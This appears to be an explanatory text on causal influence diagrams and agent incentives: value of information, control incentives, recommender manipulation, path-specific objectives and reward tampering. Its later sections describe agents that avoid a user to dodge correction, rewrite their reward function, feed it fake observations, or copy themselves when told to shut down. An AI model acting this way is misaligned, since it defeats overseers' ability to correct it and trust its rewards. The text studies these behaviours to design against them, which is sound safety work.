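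The repetition matters because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. Suppose the gardener looks outside at breakfast and decides what to write on a note. At noon the gardener reads the note, looks outside again and decides about the sprinkler. The weather doesn't change in between. At first, the link from rain to the breakfast decision is requisite, because the note could affect the sprinkler. But the note is useless to someone who can see the rain, so the link from the note to the noon decision is removed. The breakfast decision then can't affect the utility, so the link from rain to that decision is removed too. The order of removal does not affect the final graph.

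Proving completeness was harder, because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. If two players on the same team both see a coin toss, and the team earns a point when the second player names the result, the first player doesn't need to see the coin. The proof needs a more elaborate model in which the first player has a reason to look.

Van Merwijk and colleagues construct an example that amounts to the following game. Two closed boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a ball that is equally likely to be black or white. A fair coin toss selects box 0 (tails) or box 1 (heads). The first player opens one box and shows the ball to the second, who knows the result of the toss and then names a box and a colour. The team earns one point if the colour is right for the named box, and another if the named box is the selected one. If the first player sees the coin and opens the selected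 box, the team always earns 2. A first player who can't see the coin opens the wrong box half the time. The second player then does best to name the unopened box and guess the colour, which earns 1.5 on average. The team averages 1.75 overall, so letting the first player see the coin is worth 0.25.

The theorem applies to soluble diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each can be found without knowing the rules followed at earlier ones. To test for this, one adds to each decision an extra parent that represents its rule, then checks that each decision and its original parents d-separate the rules of all earlier decisions from the utilities that decision can affect. A diagram always passes if the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions, and it can pass even if the agent forgets some of them.

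The criterion can be applied, for example, to an AI system that repeatedly receives suggested actions from a person who knows more about the reward than the system does. Under the criterion, each suggestion can have positive value of information. This supports an earlier claim by other researchers that such a system can learn about the reward from a person's orders.

The theorem covers observations of ordinary variables but not memories of the agent's own past decisions. Suppose a cook buys wine in the morning and chooses a dish in the evening, and earns a point if the two go together. Under the graphical test, the wine is a requisite observation for the evening decision. But the cook can decide in advance always to buy red wine and cook beef, and then doesn't need to check the wine before choosing the dish.

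Insoluble diagrams remain a problem. In a simple case from Carey and colleagues, the first decision can depend on a coin toss, and the second can depend only on the first. The agent earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. Observing the first decision raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, because that decision can signal how the coin landed. The diagram is insoluble because the best rule for the second decision depends on which signal the first decision uses for heads and which for tails.

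No earlier criterion had settled whether observing the first decision could be valuable in this graph. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim's 2020 criterion, the most powerful of them, can rule out some observations in insoluble diagrams, but nobody had shown that it rules out every observation that can never have value. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary. They describe a wide class of graphs, including the one in the signalling example, in which any observation has value in some model.

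They could not do the same for the remaining conditions, because agents can pass information along unexpected routes. In one of their models, the best expected utility is 10.99 with a particular observation and at most 10.95 without it. When they add two more decisions to the graph, the agent can use the two together to encode the missing value and earn the maximum of 11 without observing it directly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives only a sufficient condition for when an agent acting optimally can do without some of its observations or decisions. An analyst can therefore still rule out some observations in an insoluble diagram, but if the available tests fail to rule one out, it may be unknown whether any model exists in which that observation has value.

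## Interventions and counterfactuals: what an agent responds to and what it uses as a means

The value of information measures what an agent would gain from an extra observation. It doesn't show how the agent reacts when part of its environment changes, or which parts of the environment the agent uses to get its utility. Everitt and colleagues address these questions with three more concepts. Response incentives require only interventions, value of control requires a more flexible kind called soft interventions, and instrumental control incentives require nested counterfactuals.

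### Which changes alter the decision?

If a gardener can see whether it is raining and loses 2 units of utility by running the sprinkler, the only optimal policy is to run it just on dry days. If somebody made it rain on a dry morning, the gardener would see the rain and leave the sprinkler off, so rain has a response incentive.

For the general definition, write ε for a full set of values of the background variables. A policy responds to X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some ε such that

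D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Here D(ε) is the policy's decision in circumstances ε, and D_x(ε) is its decision in the same circumstances after the intervention. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. Comparing D(ε) with D_x(ε) is technically counterfactual reasoning, but it is easy because the definition supplies ε, so the analyst does not have to infer it from evidence.

The definition compares individual cases because a decision can respond to a variable even when changing that variable doesn't alter how often the decision is made. Suppose a policy runs the sprinkler on rainy days if a fair coin lands heads and on dry days if it lands tails. Making it rain would change the decision on every dry day, but the sprinkler would still run on half of all days.

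The words "every optimal policy" matter when more than one policy is optimal. If water were free, running the sprinkler every day regardless of rain would also be optimal. Rain would then have no response incentive, although some optimal policies would still respond to it.

The graphical criterion uses the minimal reduction, which removes the links into the decision from observations that are not requisite. A graph admits a response incentive on X if some model with that graph has one. This is the case if and only if the graph's minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. A gardener who sees both the rain and a barometer may therefore have a response incentive on the rain and on any clouds that cause it, but not on the barometer. Everitt, Fox and colleagues discuss a similar sprinkler example in *Incentives from a causal perspective* and add the groundwater level, which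 affects the lawn but which a gardener cannot respond to without some way to detect it.

The criterion is sound because some optimal policy uses only the links in the minimal reduction. If no directed path leads from X to the decision along those links, this policy does not respond to any intervention on X. To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. The last node before the decision must be a requisite observation W, which may be X itself. The theorem on the value of information gives a model in which the agent does worse without W, so every optimal policy depends on W. The last step is to choose functions along the path so that a change in X changes W.

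Response incentives matter for safety because people want AI systems to respond to their instructions, for example by switching off when told to. But the graph can only show whether an agent may have reason to respond, not whether its response would be the right one. A system that reacted to a shutdown instruction by copying itself to another computer would still be responding to the instruction. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore requires much more than a response in its analysis of shutdown. It guarantees that the system will not harm its overseer only if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

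### Fair predictions and the three steps of a counterfactual

A variable can have value of information without a response incentive. Seeing the rain would be worth 0.6 to a gardener who sees nothing, but that gardener cannot respond to the rain. The reverse occurs in the example of the system that predicts students' grades.

The system in that example observes the student's school, which depends partly on race, and the student's gender, which has no effect on the grade. The link from gender is nonrequisite and the link from school is requisite, so the minimal reduction contains the path race → school → predicted grade. Everitt and colleagues conclude that there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender. Learning a student's race would not improve the predictions of a system that already observes the school, but the system may still give that student a different prediction because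 of race.

This connects response incentives to a definition of fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute, such as race, if changing the attribute would not have changed the probability of any decision about a person. Write a for the person's actual attribute, a′ for another value and pa^D for what the system observed about the person. The condition is that, for every decision d,

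P(D_{a′} = d | pa^D, a) = P(D = d | pa^D, a)

The left-hand side combines facts about an actual person with an intervention that contradicts one of them. We compute it in the same three steps as the answer to the question about yesterday's grass in the garden with the timer. These steps are usually called abduction, intervention and prediction. Abduction was trivial in that garden because a running sprinkler proved that the day was dry. Normally the evidence is weaker. Suppose a gardener cannot see the rain and follows the barometer that is right on 95% of days. Yesterday it read "dry", the gardener ran the sprinkler, and the grass was green. Would the grass have been green with the sprinkler off?

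1. Abduction updates the probabilities of the background variables to fit what happened. The barometer reads "dry" on 680 days in 1,000, and only 15 of those are rainy, so the probability that it rained yesterday falls from 0.3 to 15/680, or about 0.022. The green grass provides no further evidence, because the sprinkler would have made it green anyway.
2. Intervention replaces the gardener's policy with Sprinkler = 0.
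3. Prediction recalculates the grass from the updated probabilities and the changed model. Without the sprinkler, only rain makes the grass green, so the answer is 0.022.

Skipping abduction would give 0.3, the answer for an average day. For a student, abduction means inferring from the student's race and school what other circumstances led to that school. Intervention means changing the race, and prediction means working out which school the student would then have attended and what grade the system would have predicted.

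Everitt and colleagues prove that an attribute has a response incentive if and only if every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. For example, if race has a response incentive, the most accurate predictors are all unfair, however they were trained. If race has no response incentive, at least one of the most accurate predictors is fair, although training may still produce an unfair one.

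Whether this is the right standard is disputed. Carey and colleagues (2020) consider a system that estimates a driver's risk of a car accident. In their example, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. The system sees the driver's address and marital status, and aims to predict recorded accidents. Race has a response incentive, but marital status does not, because it is irrelevant to accidents. Age does not have one either, because it affects accidents but not anything the system sees.

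Critics object that counterfactual fairness rules out too much, since an attribute may influence a decision only through a variable that is reasonable to use. One remedy is to specify which causal paths are unfair. Carey and colleagues suggest instead finding an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. This combined test finds no such incentive in their own example, the accident predictor, because race adds nothing to the prediction once the address is known. That result is hard to accept, since the system would rate some drivers as riskier because of their race, even though they have no more accidents than anyone else.

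### What the agent would change if it could

Unlike a response incentive, which concerns influence on the agent, the value of control concerns the agent's influence on other variables. The value of control of a variable X is how much the agent's maximum expected utility would increase if the agent could choose how X is set.

If the gardener could make it rain every day, the sprinkler could stay off and the expected utility would be 10. Without that power, the highest attainable expected utility is 8.6, so the value of control for rain is 10 − 8.6 = 1.4.

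An ordinary intervention, which sets a variable to a constant, is enough for rain but not for the barometer. A gardener who sees only the barometer has an expected utility of 8.29. Fixing the barometer at "wet" or at "dry" would make it useless and reduce the expected utility to 8. Repairing it so that it always matched the weather would raise the expected utility to 8.6. This repair is a soft intervention, which replaces a variable's function with another function of the same inputs. The repaired barometer still depends on the rain, but without the errors.

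Everitt and colleagues define the value of control using soft interventions for this reason. X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g]

where U is the agent's total utility and g is a new function for X. The right-hand side maximises over the policy and the new function together. The agent therefore knows about the change and adapts to it, whereas the definition of a response incentive keeps the policy fixed.

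A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may pass through the decision, as the barometer's path does. If the gardener can also see the rain, the minimal reduction removes the link from the barometer to the decision. No directed path then runs from the barometer to a utility node, so repairing the barometer has no value.

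The new function may use only the old inputs because the soundness argument needs the graph, and therefore its minimal reduction, to stay the same after the change. Some optimal policy in the changed model then uses only the links in that reduction. If the reduction contains no directed path from X to the utility, the change in X does not affect this policy's utility. The same policy would have achieved the same utility in the original model, so the change cannot have raised the best attainable utility.

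To prove completeness, one constructs a model in which controlling X is valuable. If the path avoids the decision, X is 0 and each later variable on the path, including the utility, copies the one before it, so setting X to 1 raises the utility from 0 to 1. If the path passes through the decision, the model starts with a poor observation that changing X would improve.

A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no way to control it. The gardener would like it to rain every day but can't make it rain. This distinction doesn't matter much in the garden, but someone assessing a recommender wants to know what the algorithm can change.

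### Splitting a decision in two

Everitt and colleagues offer a way to test whether an agent has reason to control a variable X that it already influences. *Incentives from a causal perspective* explains their test with an imagined agent that has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. X has an instrumental control incentive if changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility. Offering the agent full control of X instead would only measure the value of control again.

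On a dry day, the gardener runs the sprinkler and gets a utility of 8. To test whether the gardener has an incentive to control the grass, we let one copy of the decision determine the grass and another determine the cost of the water. If we switch off only the first copy, the grass turns brown while the gardener still pays for the water, and the utility falls to −2. Green grass therefore has an instrumental control incentive. Rain does not, because the sprinkler doesn't affect rain, so switching off a copy that acted only through rain would leave the utility unchanged.

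The formal definition expresses the two copies as a nested counterfactual. X_d is the value that X would have had under decision d. U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X takes this value while the decision itself remains what it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some observation pa^D with positive probability and some alternative decision d such that

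E[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E[U | pa^D]

The notation is easiest to read from the inside out. In the garden, X is the grass, d is "off" and pa^D is a dry morning. The innermost part, Grass_off, is the state the grass would have been in without the sprinkler, which is brown. Putting brown grass into the utility function while the sprinkler is on gives −2. Readers can easily mistake this for U_d, the utility if the gardener had left the sprinkler off. U_d is 0, because the gardener would also have saved the cost of the water.

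The graphical criterion is the simplest of the four. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node through X, where X may be the utility node itself. The proof is short. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X_d equals X, and substituting one for the other changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to the utility, the substitution changes X but not the utility. If there is a path through X, consider a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it. The agent does best by choosing 1, which gives a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under the decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

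For a gardener who sees both the rain and the barometer, the concepts come apart as follows:

| Variable | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Yes | 1.4 | No |
| Barometer | No | 0 | No |
| Green grass | No | 1.4 | Yes |

The gardener cannot respond to the grass because it turns green only after the decision. The grass has a value of control of 1.4 because a gardener who could make it green directly would save the cost of the water and get 10 every day.

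An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if holding that variable at the value it would have had under a different decision would change the utility, whether up or down. This is slightly broader than using the variable as a means to an end, which is how the term is often read. Suppose we draw the water bill as a separate variable between the sprinkler and the utility. On a dry day, holding the bill at what it would have been with the sprinkler off raises the utility from 8 to 10. The bill then has an instrumental control incentive, even though receiving a bill is not the reason for running the sprinkler. To tell a means from an unwanted side effect, an analyst has to calculate whether the utility rises or falls, which the graph does not show. Definitions of intention, found in more advanced literature, address this distinction more directly.

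### The recommender in numbers

The path from posts to opinions to clicks satisfies the graphical criterion, so the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on opinions. An example with invented numbers shows what the nested counterfactual adds.

Suppose the algorithm shows a user a series of either neutral or polarising posts. The variable for the user's opinions has two values, calm and agitated. Neutral posts leave the user calm and polarising posts leave the user agitated. The number of clicks depends on both the posts and the user's state:

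| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 3 | 5 |
| Polarising posts | 2 | 6 |

The algorithm can get 3 clicks by showing neutral posts or 6 by showing polarising ones, so the optimal policy is to show polarising posts. If it still showed polarising posts but the user had the opinions that neutral posts would have left, the user would be calm and clicks would fall from 6 to 2. This difference establishes an instrumental control incentive on opinions, and because clicks fall, the change in opinions is a means of getting clicks rather than something that reduces them. It is the only reason to show polarising posts, because calm users click on them less than on neutral ones (2 clicks rather than 3).

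The fall of four clicks is what Pearl (2001) called a natural indirect effect. The natural indirect effect of changing a decision from d to d′ is the change in the outcome when the decision stays at d but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had under d′. Here d is polarising and d′ is neutral, so the effect is 2 − 6 = −4. Carey and colleagues note that the incentive can be defined equivalently in terms of these effects. It exists if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect through X in some situation the agent may face.

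A natural direct effect is the effect of changing the decision while the intermediate variable keeps its original value. Switching from neutral to polarising posts while the user stays calm has a direct effect of 2 − 3 = −1 click. The total effect of the switch is 6 − 3 = 3 clicks, a direct loss of one and a gain of four through the user's opinions.

The indirect effect depends on the starting point. If we start with neutral posts and agitate the user as polarising posts would have done, clicks rise from 3 to 5, so the indirect effect is 2 rather than 4. This is because agitation increases clicks on polarising posts more than on neutral ones. Adding the direct effect of −1 to an indirect effect of 2 would give 1, which is two fewer than the total increase of 3 clicks.

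The designers cannot stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change what they reward the algorithm for. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. The user was originally calm, so only the first column of the table counts. Neutral posts now earn 3 and polarising posts earn 2, so the algorithm does best by showing neutral posts. In the graph, an arrow now runs to the reward from the original opinions instead of the later ones. The path from posts to later opinions no longer continues to the reward, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the later opinions.

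This design depends heavily on the model that predicts the clicks. If the engineers trained it on records of users who saw long series of posts, every user in the polarising group would have been agitated. The model would then predict 6 clicks for polarising posts, which would restore the old incentive. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who have each seen only one post, or building in the assumption that different posts have independent effects.

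They also warn about proxies. Suppose polarising posts kept people on the site longer, whatever their opinions, and the company rewarded the algorithm for time on the site. The algorithm would choose polarising posts without any instrumental control incentive on opinions, but opinions would change just as much.

A similar problem can arise without a proxy. If calm users clicked on polarising posts four times instead of twice, the redesigned algorithm would earn 4 by showing them and 3 by showing neutral posts. So it would show the polarising posts and agitate its users as a side effect. In his thesis, Carey introduces the term "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether or not the influence helps it get utility. The redesign removes the instrumental control incentive on opinions, but an impact incentive can remain.

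### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this redesign into a general method. They call part of an environment delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political views are an example. To reward a recommender for giving people the right opinions, its designers would have to decide which opinions those were, and it might be unethical to try. An asset's price may be delicate because a trading system that influenced it on purpose could be breaking the law.

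The method trains the agent to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate variables. Write Z for these variables, a for the action under evaluation and ā for a default action. The agent's objective is

U_{a, Z_ā}

This is the utility of taking action a with Z at the value it would have had under the default. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same nested counterfactual as a test, but here it is the quantity to maximise.

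The designers have to choose the default, and their choice can reverse the result. With neutral posts as the default, the recommender compares 3 with 2, as it did after the redesign. With polarising posts as the default, it evaluates both kinds of post for an agitated user and compares 5 with 6, so it shows polarising posts. Neither recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because the algorithm's choice no longer affects the opinions that enter its objective, but the second would still agitate people.

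Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways of choosing the values for Z. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate variables would develop under a trusted policy. A simpler way is to use a rule for how they normally change. The simplest is to freeze them at their present values, which is reasonable if they would not have changed much anyway. In all three, the values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Several earlier proposals are versions of this method, including some designed to stop agents tampering with their own reward.

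In their first experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 because the ice cream has partly melted by the end. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues gave another agent a path-specific objective that froze the person's position on the path. This agent valued the short path as if the person were still blocking it, even after a push, so it took the long one.

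They then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time. Sometimes it pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. The agent still responded to the person's position, but did not deliberately change that position to reach the ice cream. In this small example, the designers could also have penalised pushing people into rivers. The method is meant for cases where designers could not write down the right penalty.

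#### Repeated decisions

A real recommender chooses posts many times, but the incentive definitions cover a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply them to repeated decisions. An analyst can treat the whole policy as one large decision, but then cannot tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, the analyst can hold all decisions but one fixed. Farquhar and colleagues use the second approach and evaluate each action assuming that the agent will later follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

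Holding the other decisions fixed can be misleading if they would adapt. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them by predicting the reward. The actor is trained to get a high score, which depends directly on the action, not on the action's effect on the environment. The graph therefore has no path from the actor's decision through the environment to its score, and under the criterion, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the environment. But the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the environment.

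Repetition also makes the objective harder to estimate. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal to the site. Loyalty leads to more clicks later, which the designers are happy to reward, but it may also change the user's preferences, which are delicate. Calculating the path-specific objective requires two values for the same user's loyalty. The value that follows from the chosen post is used for loyalty's direct effect on clicks, and the value that follows from the default post is used for its effect on preferences. No user can have both levels of loyalty at once, so no experiment can measure the result. For this reason, path-specific effects over more than one time step are generally not identifiable, even from randomised experiments.

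A simulator avoids the problem because it can simulate the same user twice with the same random numbers, once with each post, and combine the results. Outside a simulator, the designers need further assumptions about how the counterfactual outcomes relate to one another. A poor estimate still removes the incentive as long as the values for Z don't depend on the action, though the agent may then optimise something nobody wanted.

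#### When removing the incentive is not enough

The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences in many directions and most can think critically about them. This is an empirical claim that a graph cannot settle. A single example can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability is much harder.

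In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal when they clicked on an article, and they became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the system could legitimately build. They trained ordinary systems and three versions with path-specific objectives, one for each way of choosing the values for Z, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

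All three versions slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Simulating a trusted policy, in this case one that recommended articles at random, worked slightly better than the two simpler methods. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the designers intended. But none of the three stopped the drift. In this simulation, users become more interested in anything they see repeatedly, and an accurate system repeatedly shows them what they already like. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the system chose every article at random.

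## Reading a reward tampering analysis step by step

A recommender can change its users' opinions to get more clicks without interfering with the click count, but some agents might be able to interfere with the count itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses such agents. The 2021 revision of this 2019 paper divides reward tampering into two problems. An agent may influence its reward function, for example by rewriting the program that calculates the reward, or it may feed that program false information.

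The paper makes nine claims about which agents have a reason to tamper. A reader who can follow directed paths, use d-separation and work through a counterfactual knows most of what is needed to check them. The rest is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to maximise reward over time, which causal inference textbooks barely cover.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ, the agent receives a reward Rₜ that depends on the state, and it chooses an action Aₜ. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards.

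Suppose an agent has three steps and earns a reward of 1 at each step when a diamond is in a goal area. The diamond is one push away from the area. If the agent pushes it immediately, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If it waits one step, the total is 1.

In a causal influence diagram of an MDP, each state has arrows to its reward and the next state, and an information link to the agent's action. Each action has an arrow to the next state. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, which is the Markov property. In terms of d-separation, conditioning on S₂ and A₂ blocks every path from S₁ and A₁ to S₃.

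These diagrams contain several decisions, but the criteria in *Agent Incentives* apply only to diagrams with one. Most of the tampering analysis needs only the easier half of the criterion for instrumental control incentives, and that half holds for any number of decisions: an agent can't use a variable to get reward unless a directed path leads from one of its actions through that variable to a reward.

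Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. This is narrower than an instrumental control incentive, which also covers influence that lowers utility.

### A reward function that the agent can change

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the reward is

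Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

The user wants Θ_diamond to be 1 and Θ_rock to be −1, but the agent starts with these values swapped. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. The agent can also avoid the user, and it can switch either value between 1 and −1 by stepping on a special tile.

In a textbook structural causal model, the functions are fixed unless someone outside the model intervenes. Here the agent can replace the reward function by acting within the model, so the reward function has to be a node. Θₜ is the reward function in use at step t, and Θ* is the one the user intends. The agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), but the user wants it to receive R(Sₜ; Θ*). The gardener's pump was the same type of node, since it determined how the sprinkler affected the grass.

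The user hopes the agent will earn reward by moving objects, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But the agent can also affect its reward by changing the reward function, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

An agent that lets the user correct the reward function also influences Θ₂, so the arrows alone don't show that using the second path is wrong. The modeller therefore has to list the conditions under which the user expects the reward function to be correct. In the gridworld, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the special tiles. Tampering with the reward function means influencing it by breaking one of these conditions.

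A standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, will set both values to 1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds. With one rock and one diamond on the board, it ends up earning 2 at every step, although the reward function the user intended would give 0.

### Planning with the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. When such an agent plans at step k, it evaluates every future state it predicts with its current reward function, so it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Setting both values to 1 no longer helps the agent, because the current function still assigns −1 to the diamond.

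However, the agent's goal can now change from one step to the next. It may push rocks into the goal area and later, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI, and distinguish two kinds of agent. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if they will follow its current reward function.

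Suppose again that the board has one rock and one diamond, and that the shortest route to both passes the user. The table shows the result each agent predicts and the score per step that its initial reward function gives that result.

| Route | TI-considering agent predicts | TI-ignoring agent predicts | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | Diamond in goal area, −1 | Rock in goal area, 1 | Diamond in goal area |
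| Around the user | Rock in goal area, 1 | Rock in goal area, 1 | Rock in goal area |

The TI-considering agent walks around the user, keeps its mistaken reward function and collects the rock. The TI-ignoring agent sees no advantage in the detour, so it passes the user, who corrects the reward function. It then collects the diamond, although it had predicted that it would collect the rock. The design relies on this wrong prediction.

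In the diagram of the TI-considering agent, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ shows why the agent avoids the user. The reward function at step 2 determines the next action, which affects a state that the agent cares about now. Everitt and colleagues draw the agent at each step as a separate decision-maker because its goal may differ from step to step, so the analysis requires some of the theory of diagrams with several agents.

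The diagram of the TI-ignoring agent has no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, so no directed path runs from Θ₂ to any reward. This can confuse a reader who knows causal graphs from textbooks, because the new reward function actually does affect the next action. The diagram represents the situation the agent plans for, which differs from its actual situation.

Which agent is better depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. A TI-ignoring agent neither resists correction nor seeks it. If the user stood in a far corner of the board, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect the rock.

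### Three missing arrows

The conclusions about both agents depend on the diagrams leaving out certain arrows. Everitt and colleagues state these omissions as three assumptions about the reward function.

| Assumption | Missing arrows | What can happen if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Private | From the reward function to later states | Other people can inspect the reward function, so the agent installs a cooperative-looking one to win their trust |
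| Uninformative | From the intended reward function to states | The agent provokes the user into changing the reward function because the change reveals something useful |
| State-based | From later reward functions to the rewards that the current one assigns | The current function pays a bonus if its successor is generous, so the agent installs a generous successor |

Under all three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. Under the private and state-based assumptions alone, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function.

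The private and state-based assumptions rule out directed paths, but the uninformative assumption requires d-separation. Suppose a user who wants diamonds will later unlock a diamond store. The user's wishes then affect both the reward function and a later state, which forms the fork Θ₂ ← Θ* → S₃. Conditioning on S₂ and A₂ does not block this path, so a change in the reward function is evidence about whether the store will open. A TI-considering agent has a reason to seek this evidence because it could use it to choose its next action. A TI-ignoring agent lacks this reason because it plans as though it will never see later reward functions.

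Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. For example, an agent whose source code is public does not have a private reward function. Because the assumptions are stated as missing arrows, a designer can at least see what to check.

### Learning what the user wants

A TI-ignoring agent can't prepare for a correction it expects. Everitt and colleagues examine two designs that can prepare for one, both of which calculate reward from something the agent can't influence.

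A direct learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ*), without observing Θ*. It learns about Θ* from data that the user provides, such as answers to questions. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to Θ*, so the agent can't tamper with it. The agent can still influence the data, but every directed path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions. Its only reason to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative, which is the same reason the gardener had to repair the barometer.

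Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the user wants a diamond or a rock. Its reward is 1 for delivering the right object and −1 for delivering the wrong one, so its expected reward is 0 if it has to guess. If the user's answers are right 95% of the time, asking raises this to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the agent rigs the answer so that it is always "rock", the answer carries no information about what the user wants and the expected reward falls back to 0, so the agent has no incentive to rig it. However, interrogating the user until the answers were 99% reliable would raise the expected reward to 0.98, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might do this by force.

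The calculation also depends on how likely each answer is, given what the user wants. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes Θ*, so its designers have to supply them. If the designers assume every answer is sincere, the agent will misread answers it has corrupted. If they underestimate the user's reliability, the agent may ignore a correction it should have followed.

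#### The counterfactual reward function and the twin network

The other design avoids this problem by using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The user would then have corrected the reward function, so the agent works out that it should collect diamonds. Stepping on the special tiles changes the reward function in use, but not the one the agent would have had under the safe policy.

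Everitt and colleagues represent this design with a twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. A twin network puts what happened and what would have happened in one graph. A small example is the graph for the earlier question of whether yesterday's grass would have been green if the sprinkler had been off, given that the gardener had followed a barometer that read "dry".

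The twin network has one node each for rain and the barometer, because switching off the sprinkler affects neither, and two nodes each for the sprinkler and the grass. The actual sprinkler follows the barometer, while the counterfactual sprinkler is fixed at "off". Rain has an arrow to each copy of the grass. The question is now an ordinary conditional probability: how likely the counterfactual grass is to be green, given the actual barometer, sprinkler and grass. The answer is 0.022, as before. The path barometer ← rain → counterfactual grass is open, so the barometer's reading affects the answer.

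In the twin network for the gridworld, one copy of the agent's actions follows the policy under evaluation and the other follows the safe policy. The reward depends on the actual states and the counterfactual reward function. No directed path leads from the agent's actual actions to the counterfactual reward function. This setup uses the same nested counterfactual as a path-specific objective, with the reward function as the delicate variable and the safe policy as the default.

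The agent may still have an incentive to make the actual reward function more informative about the counterfactual one. It can learn how users revise reward functions if they would revise them the same way under the safe policy. But it may ignore a genuine correction. A user who says "stop" because the agent has just broken something would not have said it under the safe policy.

### Deceiving the reward function

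An agent can also leave its reward function unchanged and feed it false information. A self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Everitt and colleagues represent such cases with a partially observed MDP, in which the reward function receives an observation instead of the true state. They add a node for how observations depend on the state. The path that allows tampering runs from the action through this node to the observation, and then to the reward.

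In the gridworld version, the agent can add pictures of diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped them to its camera lens. A standard agent covers the view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the lens clear because it needs to see, but it loses that reason if they have separate cameras.

A reward function that receives the agent's whole history of actions and observations could detect the trick. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the reward function can reward only that sequence. In the gridworld, it rewards an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who already knew the sequence could program the agent to follow it. Using the whole history also doesn't protect the reward function from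 being replaced, since the old function can't penalise anything once a new one is in use.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard made the more practical suggestion of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that predicts what it will see has to keep track of where the diamonds really are, because it may later remove the pictures and see the board again. Fake diamonds then earn no reward, as long as the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

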